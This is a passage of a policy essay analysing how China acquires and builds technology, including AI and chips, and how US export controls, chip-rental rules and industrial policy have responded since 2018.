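Foreign companies have brought technology to China in other ways. Their research spending there rose from 201.5 billion yuan in 2013 to 375.8 billion in 2023. Some of this was voluntary, but Boullenois and colleagues found that Beijing also required or pressed companies to move advanced production and research to China if they wanted to keep selling there. This helped China reduce its imports of memory chips and some medical equipment, but it worked less well where foreign companies kept their best technology at home. China offered Tesla an incentive instead, letting it own its Shanghai factory outright, partly so that local suppliers and competitors would improve.

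China has also begun to earn money by selling technology abroad. The investment bank Stifel projected in June 2025 that China would supply 37 per cent of the molecules that large drug companies licensed that year. China has moved from buying technology to making it mainly where foreign governments or companies refuse to sell, and in other fields it does both.

### Taking, and the dispute over distillation

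The best-known recent cases of taking involve chip smuggling and hacking. Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* describes how smuggling revived after Washington tightened its controls. Some travellers carry Nvidia's AI chips into China in their luggage or strapped to their bodies, while other buyers falsify the name of the final user. The foundation also points to Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese hacking group that has targeted telecommunications and technology companies in several countries.

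Smuggling doesn't fit well in the category of "taking". The smuggler buys the chip, though the purchase breaks the export laws of the seller's country. Smuggling also lets China use a chip without gaining the ability to make one. Not every smuggler works for the state, since Chinese customs officers caught one traveller trying to bring in 306 processors.

Foreign knowledge acquired legally has probably contributed more than theft. Between 2015 and 2024, 1.42 million Chinese students studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics abroad. Most founders of China's top drug companies trained in the West and worked for a leading pharmaceutical company. Samantha Du, for instance, worked for Pfizer before founding Zai Lab. The founders brought home practical knowledge of how to run trials and satisfy regulators. Theft is a poor substitute for such experience. Chinese companies tried and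 failed to steal turbine technology from General Electric, and even a successful thief would lack what engine makers have learned from decades of testing metal at high temperatures.

Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains one AI model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

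This kind of distillation is closer to taking than to transacting. The developer may well have paid for access, but OpenAI was selling answers and had not agreed to help train a rival. It is still less serious than stealing a model, because the owner's files and training methods remain secret and the developer gets only examples of what the model can do. If a company publishes a model and permits others to train on its outputs, distilling it is legal taking, like learning from any other openly available source.

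Distillation cannot explain all of China's progress in AI. A developer using it still needs chips, skilled engineers and a good model of its own to train. Copying answers also helps a follower more than a company trying to take the lead.

### Artificial intelligence

AI has had its own national plan since 2017 and was not among the ten sectors of Made in China 2025. In late 2026 the best publicly available American models are still some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The usual measure of this gap is the number of months between an American model first reaching a certain score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. The result varies with the test, and developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. The method also misses any stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

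Chinese developers have come this close with worse hardware. Nvidia holds over 90 per cent of the world market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, and Scott Kennedy considers Huawei's competing Ascend chips less powerful. SMIC and similar manufacturers can produce only a limited number of advanced chips, and Huawei and the other Chinese designers must compete for them. Kennedy expects Nvidia to improve faster than these designers, so the hardware gap may widen.

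Many Chinese developers release their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) reports that companies around the world are increasingly adopting Chinese models because they perform well and cost far less to run. Open release therefore gives China influence abroad even when its models are not the best. It also weakens the idea that China's gain must be America's loss, because American companies can use the same models. A security official would find this less reassuring, because the Chinese armed forces can use them too.

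It is less certain how far AI has spread through China's economy. The Chatham House comment describes the government as embedding it in industrial automation, logistics and financial services. Chinese factories have much of the necessary machinery, with 41 per cent of the world's installed industrial robots. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) presents this experience with robots as a foundation for factories that run on AI. But many industrial robots only repeat a fixed movement, so their number is better evidence of readiness to automate than of AI use. The government also reports that core digital industries produced over 10.5 per cent of GDP, but that figure measures the companies that supply digital technology and is little evidence of how well a furniture maker or a hospital uses it. If Ding is right about diffusion, that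 use will matter more to China's growth than a few months' difference between the best models.

### Private companies, waste and growth

The Chinese state deserves less credit for these successes than its plans suggest. From the 1980s the government tried to build a car industry through joint ventures between state-owned and foreign companies, but the state-owned partners came to depend on foreign technology. Geely, BYD and other newcomers entered the industry from the late 1990s despite rules meant to keep them out. They learned faster, and the government eventually accepted them. Private companies also transformed the drug industry, while state-owned ones still dominate the struggling aircraft industry.

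Even so, the government gave electric cars heavy support, which Scott Kennedy puts at $231 billion or more up to 2023, including rebates for buyers and tax exemptions. This support equalled 42 per cent of the value of sales in the years up to 2017 and 11 per cent in 2023, so the industry came to depend on it less. Some state-owned companies have also succeeded, building China's space station and its high-speed trains. BYD's success still counts as making, because the company had state support, but it suggests that government money works best when companies have to compete for customers.

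Much of the money was wasted. Boullenois and colleagues describe local governments backing duplicate projects in the same industries. Weak companies survive on government support, so factories can produce more than buyers want, and most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries lose money. Ballpoint pens are a smaller example. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang complained that China had to import the tips, and the government gave producers over $20 million to develop their own. A state-owned steel company announced success two years later, but in 2023 imports were still rising.

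The most serious evidence against Kennedy and Lim's argument is that China's growth has slowed during its greatest technological advance, although they expect a rising state to innovate in order to keep growing. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital cannot explain, has stagnated over the past decade. Scott Kennedy concludes that China's high-tech progress has not produced higher growth. The digital economy is too small to replace real estate, which once accounted for as much as 30 per cent of the economy, and hundreds of millions of rural Chinese never finished high school and cannot work in advanced industries. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, acknowledges that supply is strong while demand is weak, an imbalance that more factories, however advanced, will not fix.

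A defender of Kennedy and Lim could reply that innovation may be necessary but not sufficient for growth, and that China might have slowed even more without its new industries. Disposable income per head still grew by 5.4 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025, according to the plan. Andrew Kennedy wrote in 2025 that China's progress was all the more striking given obstacles such as its deficient financial system. This defence is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can observe how China would have grown without innovation.

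After ten years of stagnant productivity, China's leaders chose to put still more into technology. A government that wanted technology mainly for growth would have had good reason to change course, perhaps by spending more on households or rural schools. According to Scott Kennedy, since about 2015 China's leaders have given more weight to national security in industrial policy and less to economic costs and benefits. The drive has persisted, as Kennedy and Lim's argument implies it would, but the wish for power and security now seems to explain it better than the need for growth.

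## How the United States has responded since 2018

One can infer from Kennedy and Lim's framework that if China's technology drive harms both American security and the order that the United States prefers, Washington can be expected to act against both harms, and to keep doing so under different presidents and after trade deals. Aggarwal and Reddie (2025), in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, give the article a stronger reading, in which a dominant state in this position is "driven to intervene aggressively". American policy has tightened overall since 2018, but its reversals suggest that presidents had a good deal of choice.

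### The main measures from 2018 to 2024

In August 2018 Congress passed two laws that addressed the security externality, both intended to make it harder for China to buy sensitive technology. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Investors now had to notify the committee of certain deals involving foreign governments, and the committee could look more closely at investments in critical infrastructure. The Export Control Reform Act gave export controls a permanent legal basis and required officials to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed protection.

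The United States responded to the order externality mainly with tariffs. These followed from the Section 301 report and led in January 2020 to a "phase one" agreement, in which China promised not to press foreign companies to hand over technology. Lim had thought in 2019 that a settlement might be near. The agreement left China's industrial subsidies largely alone and most of the tariffs in place, and four months later the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei. President Biden kept the tariffs and in 2024 raised the one on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent.

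The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 fits the framework less well. It provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States and barred recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. Much of the worry behind it was that the United States relied on Taiwan for the best chips and that China might attack Taiwan. This is a security problem, but China's innovation did not cause it. The grants also resembled the Chinese subsidies that Washington had complained about.

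Two months later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a ban on exports from the United States would have achieved little. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

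In October 2023 BIS tightened these controls by adding more types of chipmaking equipment and extending the licence requirement for such equipment to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS has moved "in fits and starts" since 2022, but with a clear trend towards limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use for advanced AI, whether military or civilian. Including civilian AI stretches the idea of a security externality a long way, as Lim had feared.

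### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. American controls mostly allowed this for several years. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different limits for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

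This decision seemed to leave a second gap. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. A BIS spokesperson said this requirement had existed since 2023. But the guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips. The New York Times, for example, reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

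BIS restricted the renting of computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

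The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

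BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. This is a response to the security externality. One exemption supports that reading, since Chinese companies may still rent chips for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Those systems help Chinese platforms win customers from American ones, so an administration mainly worried about commercial competition would have had good reason to restrict them too.

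### Selling chips after all

The Trump administration opened some routes while it was closing others. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls on China. In August it let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia seems to have sold few H20s to China after that, partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. After meeting Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved customers.

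BIS changed its policy to match in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that officials had previously presumed they would refuse such applications but would now consider each one separately. Exporters had to certify that there were enough chips for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States, and check who would use them. The government now took its share as a 25 per cent tariff, charged when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this arrangement.

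Nvidia began shipping H200 chips to China in the summer, but in August it still forecast no income from them, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion worth of chips in the H200's family to China. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

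These decisions are hard to explain if the security externality dictates American policy. Collecting a quarter of an H200's price for the US Treasury does not reduce any help the chip gives the Chinese army. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months, and a different president might have been less receptive. But supporters also defend the sales on security grounds. They argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep depending on them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers to fund its own. In their view, selling a good chip, but not the best one, protects the American lead better than refusing to sell.

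Trade bargaining also shaped the controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its blacklists. China replied with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need and whose supply China dominates. The two governments then agreed a truce, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American rule until 9 November 2026 unless officials extended the delay. Washington gave up a security measure for a year because China could hurt American industry. Kennedy and Lim's two externalities help explain what the United States wants to prevent, but are little help in judging how much economic harm it will accept to prevent it.

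### Reluctant allies

The United States can't easily run these controls alone. It announced the October 2022 restrictions without its main partners in chipmaking equipment, Japan and the Netherlands, which introduced their own, narrower controls only in 2023. Andrew Kennedy observed in 2025 that wider controls might need more help from allies, and that some of them were less keen than Washington. For example, the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry, according to Morrison Foerster.

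Their reluctance is understandable, because a Dutch or Japanese manufacturer that stops selling to China loses the revenue immediately, while much of the benefit goes to the American armed forces. Some of Malaysia's growing data-centre business depended on Chinese customers. With the November 2026 rule, Washington tries to overcome such reluctance by threatening penalties. The rule singles out five countries, including Thailand, a US treaty ally. Washington would have less need for threats if China's rise harmed all supporters of the existing order equally.

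### Do the controls slow China down?

The best recent evidence that they do comes from two Chinese AI companies. Moonshot AI normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

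The new rule has probably not caused much of this delay yet. One of the sources attributed it partly to better safeguards against distillation, which American AI companies introduced themselves. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast by unnamed people who assumed a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows licences and gives existing data centres until February. The market for rented chips may have reacted sooner. Data centres in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent within weeks, from $7.72 to $7.19.

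Moonshot's dependence on foreign computing power also affects how to interpret its earlier success. Its Kimi K3 model came close to the leading American systems in 2026 with comparatively little computing power. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop the model. If they are true, Kimi K3's performance, which had looked like proof that the controls had failed, is evidence that restricted hardware got past them, and only weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do without American chips.

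The opposite reading is that the controls speed up the self-reliance they are meant to prevent. Tan and colleagues' newspaper evidence supports this for the years after the ZTE ban, and China's recent treatment of the H200 does too. Washington approved sales of the chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing held back most of the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, some sixty times as many as each of several large internet companies had obtained. Lifting American restrictions may not reverse the push for self-reliance once they have convinced Beijing that dependence is dangerous.

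A shortage of chips may also push engineers to make models more efficient. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Such efficiency gains help a company that is short of chips, but American developers can look for them too and apply them to far more hardware.

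The two readings concern different periods, so both may be right. In 2026 the controls are slowing Chinese developers, because Huawei and SMIC cannot yet replace the chips Nvidia would otherwise sell them. Over a decade, the controls may lead China to build its own chip industry faster, or more completely, than it would have if it had felt sure of its foreign supply. This second effect is harder to see at present, and nobody can measure it well because Beijing's drive for its own chips began long before most of the controls. The case for controls is therefore strongest if the next few years of AI will matter much more than the years after them.

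### Growing more alike

Lim was largely right that American industrial policy would move towards China's, at least in its methods. Besides the CHIPS Act, the Biden administration backed green technology through the Inflation Reduction Act. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of grants to Intel, most of them from the CHIPS Act, into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. China's state chip fund had invested in Tsinghua Unigroup in much the same way. The American government had also begun to take a share of the revenue from chips that it allowed Nvidia to sell to China, although it had long complained about state interference in business.

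China has also borrowed from the United States in export controls. The rare earth controls it announced in October 2025 covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. Lim had mainly expected borrowing in the other direction, with American policy becoming more like China's.

Government intervention of this kind is not entirely new. Aggarwal and Reddie point out that the American government heavily funded the early internet, GPS and biotechnology, often through its defence and space agencies, while officially praising free markets. They call this *covert industrial policy*, and they think governments differ more in how openly they intervene than in whether they do. Compared with that history, the Intel stake is a more open intervention as well as a change in policy.

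The stake in Intel also gives Washington much less control than Beijing has over its state-owned companies. The US government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, whereas Chinese state companies have Communist Party committees that take part in major decisions. The two governments now use many of the same industrial policy tools, but the United States has used them for less time, less consistently and with less commitment. Kennedy notes that even under Biden, federal research agencies received much less than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised.

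### Kennedy's advice

Andrew Kennedy has written twice since 2018 about what the United States should do. *The Resilience Requirement* (Kennedy 2023) describes a dilemma. By staying open to collaboration with China, the United States and its partners gain scientific knowledge and prosperity, and they keep China usefully dependent on the outside world. But China may also use foreign technology in its armed forces or for surveillance of its citizens. Closing off reduces these risks but gives up some of the benefits. It also makes China push harder for self-reliance and may divide Washington from its partners. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong and the protests over the AI Diffusion Rule suggest that Kennedy was about right on both of these effects.

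In "America's Advantages" (2025), Kennedy divides American policy into defence and offence. Defence means denying technology to China through investment screening and export controls. Kennedy considers these measures important and thinks the United States could make more use of them, but he doubts that they will be enough. Their effect depends on the technology and on who else sells it, allies may not join in, and buyers have often evaded the controls. He therefore thinks the United States also needs offence, which means investing in its own technological leadership.

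He found American offence disappointing, with recent policies ranging "from inadequate to self-defeating". Besides the shortage of research money, he questioned whether the government had the expertise to choose promising technologies and whether the country had enough skilled workers for new chip factories. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a main source of money for basic research, by more than half. A government that felt compelled to defend its technological lead by every available means would be unlikely to propose such a cut.

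Research spending has practical advantages over denying China technology. It does not depend on Dutch or Malaysian cooperation, and it gives Beijing no new reason to fear for its supply of chips. But it works slowly, and some of its results will reach China through published papers and returning students. Kennedy's case for doing both is sensible because controls can delay a rival while investment at home has time to produce results.
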